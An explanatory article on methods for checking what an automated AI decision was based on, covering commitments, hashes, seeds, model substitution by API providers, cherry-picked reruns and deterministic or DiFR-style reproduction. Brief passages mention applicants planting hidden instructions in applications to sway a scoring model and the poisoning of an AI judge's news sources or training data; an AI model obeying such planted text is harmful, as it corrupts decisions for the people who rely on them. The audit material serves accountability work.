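# Methods for verifying what an automated AI decision was based on

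## What can be checked about an automated decision, and by whom

Verifying an automated decision means checking what an AI system did when it produced the decision, using evidence other than the word of the organisation that runs the system. That organisation, which is also responsible for the result, is the decision-maker. The verifier is whoever does the checking, such as the affected person, a contract partner, an auditor, a regulator, a court or the public. Methods range from publishing a prompt to proving a computation mathematically, and they differ in what they establish and how much they require of the verifier.

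In an invented example, a research funder uses a language model, a program that generates text, to score several hundred grant applications from 0 to 100 against a written rubric. Applications scoring 65 or more go on to human reviewers, and the rest fail. One applicant, who wants to build a network of cheap flood sensors, receives a 61 and a two-sentence explanation that describes her work plan as thin. She asks what the score was based on.

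In June 2026 CRANE, a cyber security research network in Britain, invited proposals for pilot projects. It told applicants in the call document that it might use AI tools in the initial assessment, that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that a panel would make the final ranking (CRANE, 2026). The document doesn't name a model or include a prompt, although CRANE promised to keep a record of the decision-making process until 2030. In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the proposals before any human read them. CRANE agreed to redo the review after a backlash, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). A new review doesn't show applicants what the original decisions were based on.

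### How a language model arrives at a number

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a number. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine how it responds. The prompt is the text the funder gives the model, which here consists of the instructions and the rubric, followed by the application. The model uses this text to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

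Engineers call the picking step sampling, and it usually involves chance. Suppose that each two-digit number is one token and that, where the score belongs, the model gives 58 a probability of 0.20, 61 a probability of 0.35, 64 a probability of 0.25 and 66 a probability of 0.20. The software lays these probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and draws a random number. A draw of 0.42 falls between 0.20 and 0.55, the range for 61, so the model's output is 61. A draw of 0.87 would have produced 66, and the applicant would have passed.

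The seed is the number that fixes these random draws. Rerunning the model with the same seed should give the same score, but the result can differ slightly. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI bargaining agents, notes in an appendix that the common serving program vLLM does not repeat seeded sampling exactly when it processes requests in batches. The score also depends on settings such as the temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of a 66 in the example falls from 20% to about 15%.

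The model, prompt, inputs, settings, seed and output of one decision make up its decision record.

### Three questions about the 61

The applicant's request can mean several things, and people often run them together.

**What ran, and on what?** The applicant may want to know which model scored her, with which prompt and settings, and on which version of her application. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, reduce the core of this to an equation, Output = Program(Input). They distinguish computational integrity, the assurance that the equation holds, from data integrity, the assurance that the program got its data from the right source. Neither establishes that the data is true. In their example, a system can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. Likewise, a perfect decision record shows that the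 model received the applicant's budget, but not whether the budget is realistic.

**Which inputs made a difference?** An applicant may want to know whether a longer work plan or a different university on the cover page would have raised her score. The record of a single run doesn't show this, so somebody has to change one input and run the model again, or measure the effect another way. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) did this for reviews by large language models (LLMs), altering parts of grant proposals to see how the reviews changed.

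**What process inside the model led to the output?** She is asking how the weights turned several thousand words into a score of 61 rather than 66. The two sentences about a thin work plan may not name the actual cause of the score, even though they read as an explanation. The software sampled them token by token, just as it sampled the score. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) includes inspecting a model's written reasoning among seven verification mechanisms, and notes that doubts about the faithfulness of that reasoning limit its use.

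Now suppose the funder gives an auditor everything: the weights, the prompt, the application exactly as the model received it, the settings and the seed. The auditor runs the model and gets 61. This fully establishes which model ran and on what input, but not whether the applicant lost her four points because of the work plan or the name of the university. Even if a further test showed that changing the university raises the score to 66, the auditor still wouldn't know how the model got from the name to the score.

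A real dispute in New York was similar. In April 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a US cost-cutting unit, terminated more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. They asked ChatGPT "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion, and requested a yes or no with a brief explanation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. They did not define DEI, and a former DOGE employee testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term, according to the Miami Herald (2026). So even though the exact prompt is public, it was not known what the model had counted as DEI. The judge refused to let the government shift responsibility onto the chatbot.

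### How a decision record can be false

All of this depends on the record being accurate. The funder's file might list a model, a rubric, a complete application and a score of 61, and any of these entries could be wrong, possibly without the funder's knowledge.

**Another model.** Many organisations rent a model through an API, a connection over which their software sends requests to someone else's computers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a provider might run in place of the advertised model: a smaller one from the same family, a copy with less precise weights, a fine-tuned variant or a different model altogether. This does happen. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 access points of cheap, unofficial resellers and found that 45.83% failed a fingerprint test for the model they advertised and another 12.5% deviated substantially from the official version. These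 figures are weak evidence about a funder that buys directly from a developer. A provider can also swap the model on only a small share of requests, which *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies as the hard case for an auditor who sees only the returned text. Substitution is also harder to detect because honest providers may run the same model in different ways.

**The prompt can be changed.** Someone at the funder might tighten the rubric after the deadline, or the provider might add instructions that the funder never sees. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) therefore counts hidden prompts as part of the configuration that a provider has to specify exactly, along with the weights, number formats and sampling rule.

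**The input may be edited or incomplete.** *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a system for a case almost identical to the invented one and calls this threat "input silencing". In Bicakci's version, an insider helps the applicant by removing passages that would have lowered the score. Removing a strong annex would hurt the applicant instead. Content can also be lost by accident. If the funder's software loses a table while converting a PDF to plain text, the work plan really is thin in the version that reaches the model. In the humanities case, DOGE staff acknowledged that they had examined no applications or underlying materials when they flagged grants, according to CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"*.

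**An altered output.** The model produces 66, and someone with access to the database stores 61.

An official can run the model many times and record only the result they want. With the probabilities above, one run in five gives 66, so an official who wants the applicant to pass has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing at least one 66 in ten runs. An official who wants her to fail will usually need only one run. The record of the chosen run is genuine, including the seed, but it omits the other runs.

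Banning repeat runs would be a poor remedy, because a careful funder has good reason not to rely on a single score. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six open models score 2,267 British applications and found the individual scores inaccurate. The best model's scores, taken over ten runs with varied prompts, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relation. The applicant needs a rule, fixed beforehand, for how many runs there will be and how they combine into one score.

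### Tools for fixing a record in place

Several standard tools from cryptography make it hard to change a record after the fact, and most methods of verification build on them.

A **hash** is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the applicant hashes her PDF on the day she submits it and the funder's record later contains a different hash, the funder's file is not the one she sent. Bicakci's system stores two hashes, one of the original submission and one of the cleaned-up text that goes to the model, so that an auditor can check the conversion between them.

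A **commitment** is a published value that fixes a file's content now and lets its owner reveal it, or prove things about it, later. In a simple version, the funder publishes C = H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function, r is a long random number, m is the rubric and ‖ means the two are joined. C reveals nothing about the rubric. After the decisions, the funder discloses r and m, and anyone can recompute C. The random number is needed when the content is easy to guess. For example, a hash of a score without r conceals nothing, because anyone can hash all 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 and see which one matches.

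A **digital signature** lets anyone confirm that the holder of a particular private key signed exactly this file. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which others use to check the signature. The funder could not easily disown a signed record later, but it could sign a false one.

A **timestamp** is a signed statement by an outside authority that a particular hash existed at a particular time. A rubric whose hash was timestamped before the deadline cannot have been written after it. But the funder could have timestamped five rubrics and later presented the most convenient one.

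An **append-only log** helps with that. It is a list that accepts new entries and exposes any deletion or change. Each new state of the list typically includes a hash that depends on all earlier entries, so anyone who kept an old copy can detect tampering. If the rules require the funder to log every rubric publicly, anyone can see the four spare ones. A blockchain is an append-only log in which many computers agree on the order of entries.

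All five tools preserve what the funder recorded at a certain moment. They don't show that the model in the record is the model that ran. To establish that, a verifier needs to repeat the run or obtain stronger evidence, such as remote attestation (a statement signed by a hardware key about which software a machine loaded) or a zero-knowledge proof (a proof of correct computation that keeps the weights secret).

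### Who is checking

The same evidence can be conclusive for one verifier and useless to another, depending mostly on what they may see, what they can compute, what they understand and whom they must trust. Technical papers often specify several of these. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), for instance, assumes a verifier who can send ordinary chat requests, sees the replies but not the weights, uses at most a few hundred output tokens per audit and trusts a reference copy of the model, such as the developer's own service. Such papers give less attention to what the verifier understands, which may matter most for a rejected applicant.

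| | Applicant with a phone | Auditor with GPUs (the chips that run large models) | Court with expert help |
|---|---|---|---|
| May see | Her application, her score and whatever the funder publishes | Weights, prompts, inputs and logs, if a contract or mandate grants access | What it can order the parties to disclose, including emails and testimony |
| Can compute | Hashes, signature checks, perhaps a compact proof | Full reruns, with or without changes to the input | Whatever its experts can run |
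| Understands | A plain result such as "match" or "no match" | The method and its error rates | Law and testimony, with the technical part explained by experts |
| Must trust | The checking app and whoever published the reference values | The funder, for the completeness of the files | Experts, witnesses and the completeness of disclosure |

The applicant may be able to check a proof on her weak computer, since *FlashProve-Next* aims to produce proofs that anyone can check on an ordinary processor. A valid proof would tie her score of 61 to a published configuration, but it would not show whether that configuration was a sensible way to judge flood sensors. She also may not see the rubric. Bicakci argues for keeping it from applicants, who might otherwise write for the model instead of doing good science.

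The auditor can check more with access to the model's weights. *DiFR* (2025) checks a provider's output by replaying the model with the same randomness, and detects even subtle misconfigurations. A funder that rents a closed model cannot give the auditor this access.

Courts can check a decision through documents and testimony. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026) decided the humanities case on contemporaneous emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. According to ACLS (2026), one of the plaintiffs, documents that the government had to hand over in the litigation showed that ChatGPT was used. The testimony established who actually chose which grants to terminate, which no hash or cryptographic proof could have shown. But the ruling came in May 2026, thirteen months after the terminations, and an applicant with a small grant at stake may never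 get one. An applicant's legal right to an explanation also varies by jurisdiction.

Bicakci provides for an auditor or appeals board to act for an aggrieved applicant by comparing the hashes in her record with a public list of approved models, rubrics and prompts. The applicant then needs little computing power or expertise, but she has to trust the auditor or board and the list. Bicakci warns that a funder that maintains the list itself has a conflict of interest, and he would prefer an independent body to keep it.

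## Publishing or committing to the model, prompt and inputs

The idea of committing to a decision rule is older than the use of language models for decisions. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) asked how an agency could prove that it had applied the same rule to everyone, even if it had good reason to keep the rule secret. They called this goal procedural regularity, which means making decisions under an announced set of rules and applying them consistently in each case.

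This requires four things. The agency must use the same rule for every decision. It must fix and record the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect. Anyone who has the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce the decision. If the rule involves chance, no interested party may control the random values. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a foolish rule can meet all four requirements.

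For the research funder that gave the flood-sensor project a 61, their procedure would look like this:

1. Well before the call for applications opens, the funder publishes a commitment to its decision rule somewhere that fixes the date, such as a newspaper or an official gazette.
2. For each application, it publishes a commitment to the inputs and another to the score.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed score.
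4. Applicants, or anyone else, check that every decision refers to the same committed rule.
5. If an applicant appeals, a court or auditor orders the funder to open the commitments and checks that the contents match.

Without the proof in step 3, the commitments show that the funder had a rule, an application and a score on certain dates, but not that the rule produced the score. Proving this for a large language model takes a great deal of computation, so a funder may have an auditor rerun the model instead.

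Kroll and colleagues examine the lottery by which the United States grants 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. The State Department's software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors led the department to announce wrong results at first. It couldn't publish the list of entrants, because some people suspect winners of secretly working with the US government, and winners may face reprisals. In the proposed redesign, the department commits to its software and to all the entries, lets outsiders help choose the seed, and proves that the software gives the announced winners. Even then, it could add invented entrants to the list and give their places to people it favours, because a commitment fixes the list of inputs without showing that the list is honest.

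A decision-maker can also publish random characters in place of a real commitment, or destroy the file needed to open it. Everyone can then see that something is wrong, but they can't tell what it is. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the overseer assume the missing file would have counted against the decision-maker, as American courts may do when a party destroys evidence.

This method works best for rules that a programmer has written down. In machine learning, the source code shows how the system was trained but not the rule it learned. A funder that uses a language model therefore has to commit to the weights, the prompt and rubric, the settings, and the software that turns applications into text.

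### Choosing the judge before the bet

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so someone has to decide whether it did. At Kalshi, a US exchange, two employees each enter a result and an AI agent checks both against its own answer, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts*. At Polymarket, a rival, anyone can propose a result by putting up a deposit. If someone challenges the proposal, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polymarket market with about $7 million in trades on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April 2025. The market settled as "Yes", although the two countries had not reached a deal.

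In January 2026, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposed having a language model settle prediction markets. His article, *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, appeared on the site of a16z crypto, the crypto arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Both Hall and the firm could profit from AI judges. Hall works with a16z crypto's research lab and advises startups and blockchain protocols, and the firm has invested in Gensyn, which runs a market settled by AI (The Block, *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*).

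Under Hall's scheme, the creator of a contract specifies the criteria for settling it, the exact model (identified by a timestamped version) and the exact prompt, and commits this specification to a blockchain. Before trading, anyone can look up the model, its prompt and the information sources it will be able to use. People who dislike the arrangement don't trade. After the event, the committed model runs with the committed prompt and consults the sources, and its judgment determines who gets paid.

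Although Hall calls this a cryptographic commitment, the specification has to be public, because Hall wants traders to know the judge's tendencies and account for them in the price. The blockchain only fixes the specification's date and prevents later changes.

He concedes several limits. A model can misread an article, invent a fact or apply the criteria inconsistently. Somebody could plant stories in the news sources that the prompt names, or try to corrupt the model's training data long in advance. If every contract has a different model and prompt, traders can't easily compare them, and each one attracts less money. People would still have to decide which models to trust and what to do about obviously wrong answers.

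If people may overrule the model after the event, traders are again betting on what those people will decide, but if nobody may, the contract pays out even on an absurd answer. The contract would have to state from the start who can overrule the model and on what grounds.

Hall's reply to concerns about errors is that the model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable". There is some evidence on both accuracy and predictability. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models the same search results for 1,189 settled Kalshi questions. The best model agreed with Kalshi 82% of the time. All three gave the same answer with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and that answer was right 98% of the time. Newer models would probably do better.

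Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested predictability more directly in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* by running each of five models three times on 259 disputed Polymarket contracts. Two models gave the same answer all three times on about 96% of the contracts, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did so on only 64%. Traders can allow for a model that always interprets a word strictly, but they can't do much about one whose answer changes between runs. Whoever starts the run may also be able to influence the result of such a model.

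Committing to a prompt's wording also doesn't determine how the model will interpret it. Hall opens with the example of a market on Venezuela's presidential election, where official information named one winner and credible reports disputed it. A careful prompt would say which source counts. If the prompt doesn't, the model chooses at settlement, much as ChatGPT had to interpret "DEI" for itself in the humanities case.

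### A version name fixes less than a hash

Traders rely on the company hosting the model to keep using the same weights under a timestamped version name, at the same numerical precision and without new hidden instructions. If the company changes any of these but keeps the name, the record on the blockchain stays the same.

A hash of the weights identifies a model much more precisely. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fill about 140 gigabytes. SHA-256 reduces this to a 32-byte hash, which anyone who has downloaded the file can recompute and compare. A mismatch doesn't show how much has changed, though. Rounding all the weights slightly would change the hash completely but leave most answers unchanged.

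Outsiders can do little with a hash if only the provider has the weights file, as is usual with closed models. The provider could still publish a hash, and a court could later order it to produce the matching file. The hash covers only the weights, so the decision-maker has to commit separately to the software that runs them, the format in which the prompt reaches the model, and the sampling settings.

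Gensyn's market, Delphi, shows a possible drawback of the stronger option. The market's creator picks a model before trading opens, its weights are fixed from then on, and anyone can rerun it, a Gensyn executive told The Block. But creators can also use hosted models, for which nobody can guarantee an identical rerun, according to Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works*. With the rerunnable models, the creator collects the evidence from the specified sources by hand, so traders can be certain about the model but have to trust the creator for the evidence. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* acknowledges that the AI judge can be wrong, but says people can trace a bad settlement to a specific prompt, model and run.

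Providers also retire hosted models. Once a provider switches off a version, nobody outside the company can run it, so an auditor can't rerun the decision even if the prompt, inputs and output survive. An appeal that takes two years may come too late for this check. CRANE promised to keep its records until 2030, and they could easily outlast its model if the model was hosted.

The problem is worse for a bet, because the model must still be available on the day of settlement. A contract on an election three years away might name an AI judge that is no longer available by then. Hall doesn't discuss this. The contract could name a successor or hand the case to a human panel, but traders would need to know about the fallback before they bet. A model with downloadable weights avoids this problem as long as somebody keeps a copy and the software and hardware to run it.

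### When to disclose, and to whom

Suppose the funder publishes its model, prompt and rubric before the deadline. Applicants can see that the rubric gives 30 points for the work plan and only five for cost, and those with cheap projects can object while the funder can still change the rubric. A drawback is that applicants can also test their drafts on the model before submitting them.

If the funder publishes only after making its decisions, nobody can use the files to test a draft application in that round. But late publication alone is weak evidence of what the funder used, because the funder has had months to edit the prompt. A commitment made before the deadline fixes this, since the published files then have to match it.

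The funder can also commit beforehand and open the commitment only to an auditor. In Bicakci's grant system, the agency publicly logs its list of approved hashes when it adopts its policy, and secure hardware hides the rubric from applicants. This protects secrets well, but applicants who never see the rubric cannot argue that it was unreasonable and must rely on an auditor to notice.

The date matters in all three cases. Kroll and colleagues describe a corrupt tax authority that picks the people it wants to audit, predicts what their tax returns will contain, and then writes a rule that will select them. A funder could do the same with applicants whose work it knows, so it should commit before the call opens, ideally before it can guess who will apply.

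Somebody will then discover a mistake in the rubric and want to correct it. Election officials in the United States have faced this problem with voting machines. The software needs certification, but in many places officials used updated, uncertified versions to get new functions or bug fixes. A funder that finds a mistake should publicly commit to the corrected rubric, explain the change and score everyone again. If it quietly uses the corrected version for only the remaining applications, it breaks its promise to judge all applicants by the same rule.

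### Choosing among runs

Even if the model and prompt are fixed, an official can secretly rerun the model until he gets the answer he wants. If each run independently gives that answer with probability p, all n runs fail to give it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of getting it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2 and n = 10, this is the 89% chance of a pass in the flood-sensor example. Even when p is much smaller, the chance becomes high with enough runs.

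| Chance of the wanted result in one run | In 10 runs | In 100 runs | In 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |

The bottom row is the most worrying, because a decision that the model would almost never reach becomes likely after a few hundred tries. A person drawing lottery balls can't repeat the draw that many times unnoticed, but as Kroll and colleagues point out, a computer can try thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes. Setting the temperature close to zero removes most of the randomness, but an official can still try different wordings of the prompt unless the funder has committed to one.

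One remedy is a seed that nobody can choose. Kroll and colleagues recommend mixing values from several sources. For the funder, this could be

seed = H(b ‖ f ‖ a ‖ i),

where H is again the hash function and ‖ joins the values. Here f is a random number that the funder committed to before the call, a is a short number that the applicant typed into her form, i is her application number, and b is a random number that an outside body publishes after the deadline. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, publishes new random numbers every few minutes. The funder can't steer the seed because it doesn't know a or b when it fixes f. The outside body can't steer it without knowing f. Including i gives each application its own seed, so that an official can't reorder the applications to give a lucky seed to a friend.

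The outside source of random numbers also needs scrutiny. Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of an American lottery association who installed software on the computer that drew the numbers, then bought winning tickets. If several sources are mixed, rigging one source isn't enough to rig the result.

Once the seed is fixed, extra runs should do no harm, since they all give the same answer. This depends on the same seed reproducing the output, which it often doesn't on ordinary AI services, because small differences in the order of calculations can change the text. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* raises this objection to Hall's scheme, noting that a trader who lost could rerun the same prompt and get the opposite answer.

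A funder can also fix the number of runs beforehand and average the scores. With the probabilities in the flood-sensor example, the expected score is 62.15. The chance that the mean of ten runs reaches the pass mark of 65 is about one in 3,200, compared with one in five for a single run. An official could still secretly repeat the whole set of ten until the mean reached 65, but he would need about 32,000 runs on average. Averaging also makes the applicant's result depend less on luck when everyone is honest.

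The funder can also record every run, including failed and abandoned ones, in an append-only log. The log won't include runs made elsewhere. If the weights are public, an official can try seeds on his own computer until he gets the result he wants, then make a single logged run with that seed. Logging is therefore most useful when he can't choose the seed. If the model is hosted, an auditor can also check the log against the provider's usage records. If the bill shows 4,000 requests and the log has 400, the auditor should ask about the rest.

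### What openness costs

Publishing the model and rubric before the deadline lets applicants optimise for them. An applicant could have another AI system write 100 versions of her work plan, score them all with the funder's model and submit the one that scores highest. If everyone does this, scores rise and bunch together, and they reflect how diligently applicants rewrote more than how good their projects are. She could also test hidden instructions to the model until she found some that worked.

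The harm from publishing a rubric depends on what it rewards. Kroll and colleagues note that people are more likely to manipulate a measure that is easy to alter, such as a test score, than one that is hard to alter, such as annual income. Rewording a work plan is much easier than building a working prototype of a flood sensor or getting a city to agree to install fifty of them. Publication therefore does less harm when the rubric relies on evidence such as a prototype or a city's agreement.

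Secrecy doesn't entirely prevent gaming. Bicakci accepts that applicants can still draw statistical conclusions from who gets funded. University offices and consultants who see many applications would presumably do so first, giving them an advantage over people applying alone that publication would remove.

Protecting personal data and trade secrets is more straightforward. A funder shouldn't post rejected applications online, and a lender has a legitimate interest in keeping its formula from competitors. Both can make their records checkable without publishing them in full, by committing to each person's inputs separately and opening each commitment only to the person it concerns.

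The benefit of publishing a system is that anyone can test it. A researcher can send it several hundred invented applications that differ only in the name of the university. The rejected applicant can change her own work plan and see whether the decision changes. An auditor can test a secret system too, but he has limited time and may not think of the right test. Testing matters because a commitment doesn't protect against a biased rule. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, since bias often comes from wider social processes rather than from the code.

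Whether to publish or only commit, and when, depends on the case. Traders need to know how a prediction market will be resolved before they bet, so the market should publish everything in advance. A tax authority should open its commitments only to an overseer, because publishing its warning signs would help tax evaders. For grants, committing before the call and publishing after the decisions seems best. Applicants can't tailor their proposals to the exact rubric in that round, and everyone can test it afterwards. The funder then has to write a new rubric for the next round or accept that applicants will write for the old one.

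### What the verifier has to do

To check a commitment on her phone, the applicant needs the exact file she submitted, because opening a document and saving it again can change its hash. She also needs the commitment, evidence of its date, and the random number that opens it, which she has to get from the funder. If the funder refuses, she needs an auditor or court that can require it to comply.

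The auditor needs the model, prompt, rubric, inputs and seed, plus the rules on the number of runs. He also has to understand the rubric well enough to say whether it matches the policy the funder announced. Both of them rely on someone having kept an independent copy of the public log. To learn whether the committed model produced the 61, they still need a rerun or evidence from the machine that made the decision.

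## Running the decision again to check it

If an auditor reruns the flood-sensor decision and gets a 61 with the same two sentences of explanation, the record is almost certainly accurate. But a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because rerunning the same decision on an ordinary AI service often produces different text.

### Why an honest rerun can differ

Computers store the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 and 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a large model performs billions of additions for every token, and small differences carry over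 from one step to the next.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, shows that the order varies mainly because the number of requests processed together does. A server groups several users' requests into a batch, and the programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, known as kernels, divide up long sums differently depending on the batch's size. The applicant's result can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The usual explanation is that a GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but this is not the main reason, because the kernels give identical results when they receive identical work.

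In one test, Thinking Machines gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the temperature to zero, so the software always picked the most probable token instead of choosing at random. The model still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

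Once one token differs, the model computes every later token from a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to an 8-billion-parameter model, first one at a time and then mixed with other traffic. The two versions of an answer often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

How much rounding matters to the funder depends on where the score appears in the output. If the score comes first, rounding matters only when the random draw falls almost exactly on the boundary between two scores. In the flood-sensor example, draws between 0.20 and 0.55 give a 61, so a draw of 0.42 gives a 61 on any machine, but a draw of 0.5500001 might give 61 on one machine and 64 on another. If the model writes a page of reasoning before the score, rounding can change any of several hundred tokens, and one changed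 token can lead to a different conclusion.

Checking whether the texts match exactly is therefore a poor test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* compared answers from commercial services with those from local copies of the same two models, using 100 questions at temperature zero, and found no exact matches. The auditor needs either arithmetic that repeats exactly or a test that allows for rounding differences.

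### Making the arithmetic repeat exactly

Thinking Machines wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

The fixed order makes processing slower because it rules out some of the shortcuts that make GPUs fast. In SGLang, the repeatable mode slows every request in the batch, including those that don't need repeatable output. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once and needed repeatable output for only one, switching on this mode cut the total rate from 931 tokens per second to 415.

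Their own system, LLM-42, first generates text the fast way. It then runs a fixed number of recent tokens through the model again, always in the same batch size, so that the kernels add in the same order. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the second pass and continues from there. Only requests that need repeatable output go through this procedure. The second pass, which Gond and colleagues call verification, is only the provider checking its own work. An outsider would still have to rerun the request on a matching system.

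*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Eigen Labs fixes the whole computing environment. Each request specifies the GPU type, driver version, software package, sampling rule and seed, and the kernels do their calculations in a fixed order. In the company's tests, two machines with H100 GPUs gave identical results in 10,000 runs. An H100 and an older A100 never matched bit for bit, although the model's internal scores differed by only about 0.0000001. Eigen Labs also found that faulty memory could change results, so it requires error-correcting memory.

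*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, Gensyn's software library for getting identical results on different types of GPU. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, and each number in the result is a long sum. To keep the results identical, RepOps adds the terms within each sum in a fixed order, though it computes many sums at the same time. Allen and colleagues mention the more radical solution of replacing floating-point numbers with integers.

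| Method | Measured cost | Limits on exact repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short answers | Same GPU type and software version |
| SGLang's repeatable mode | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second | Same GPU type and software version |
| LLM-42 | 2% fewer tokens per second when one request in 11 needs it | Tested on H100s with one model of 8 billion parameters |
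| EigenAI | 1.8% longer response time | Same GPU type, driver and software package |
| RepOps | 98% more time for a model of 8 billion parameters | Works across Nvidia GPU types, but only on a single GPU and with 32-bit numbers |

These overheads aren't directly comparable. For example, Eigen Labs measured its 1.8% with batches of eight requests, and the overhead may be higher on a busy service. The restrictions on RepOps are severe in practice, because providers usually run large models on several GPUs and with 16-bit or smaller numbers.

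If the arithmetic repeats exactly, the auditor only has to compare two hashes, and nobody can dispute whether a difference is suspicious. But the funder has to choose such a system before it makes its decisions. It also has to keep the same type of GPU and the old drivers available for appeals, which could be difficult for a body that keeps its records for several years.

### Allowing for rounding

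*DiFR* ("divergence from reference") allows for small numerical differences and measures whether they are larger than rounding can explain. Its main method, Token-DiFR, relies on the way many serving programs pick tokens. The model gives every possible token a raw score called a logit. The program generates a random number for each possible token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the logit and picks the token with the highest total. This gives each token the same chance as sampling directly from the probabilities. The seed fixes all the random numbers, so an auditor can recreate them.

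For the funder's records, the check would go like this:

1. The auditor feeds the prompt and the recorded output into his own copy of the model. The text already exists, so the model can process all of it at once, typically three to five times faster than it could write it.
2. At each position in the output, he recreates the random numbers from the seed and calculates the totals.
3. He subtracts the total of the recorded token from the highest total. If the recorded token has the highest total, the difference is zero.
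4. He caps very large differences, so that a few odd tokens don't dominate, and takes the average over many tokens.
5. He compares this average with a threshold, which he has set beforehand using honest runs on the types of hardware he considers acceptable.

Because the auditor feeds in the recorded text, an early difference can't spread. If the record contains "New York City" where his copy would have produced "Queens", he notes a small difference at that token and checks the next one as a continuation of "New York City".

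The table applies this to the token that contains the applicant's score. The logits match the probabilities in the flood-sensor example, the temperature is 1, and the random numbers are invented.

| Score | Logit | Random number | Total | Gap to the highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | −1.61 | 0.10 | −1.51 | 1.36 |
| 61 | −1.05 | 0.90 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 64 | −1.39 | 1.20 | −0.19 | 0.04 |
| 66 | −1.61 | −0.30 | −1.91 | 1.76 |

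If the recorded number is 61, everything matches. If it is 64, rounding could be the reason, because the two totals are almost equal. A recorded 66 would be very hard to explain by rounding.

In *DiFR*'s experiments with three open models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. The method could detect 4-bit quantisation (rounding the weights to four bits each to save memory) within 300 output tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Detecting reduced precision in the model's working memory, a subtler change, usually took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. For one model that ran on a mix of GPU types, the standard version of the test couldn't reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from the promised 1.0.

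The applicant's score and explanation come to perhaps 60 tokens, so the auditor would have to pool many applications. Pooling works well against a provider that always runs a cheaper model, but badly against an official who changes one score from 61 to 66, because averaging over thousands of unaltered tokens hides a single large gap. The auditor should therefore also check each score token individually, although according to *DiFR* a single token usually carries too little information for a reliable verdict.

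Token-DiFR requires the weights, the provider's sampling code and, except at temperature zero, the seed. So a customer can already spot-check providers of open models by sending requests at temperature zero, but a dishonest provider could run the right model only for those requests.

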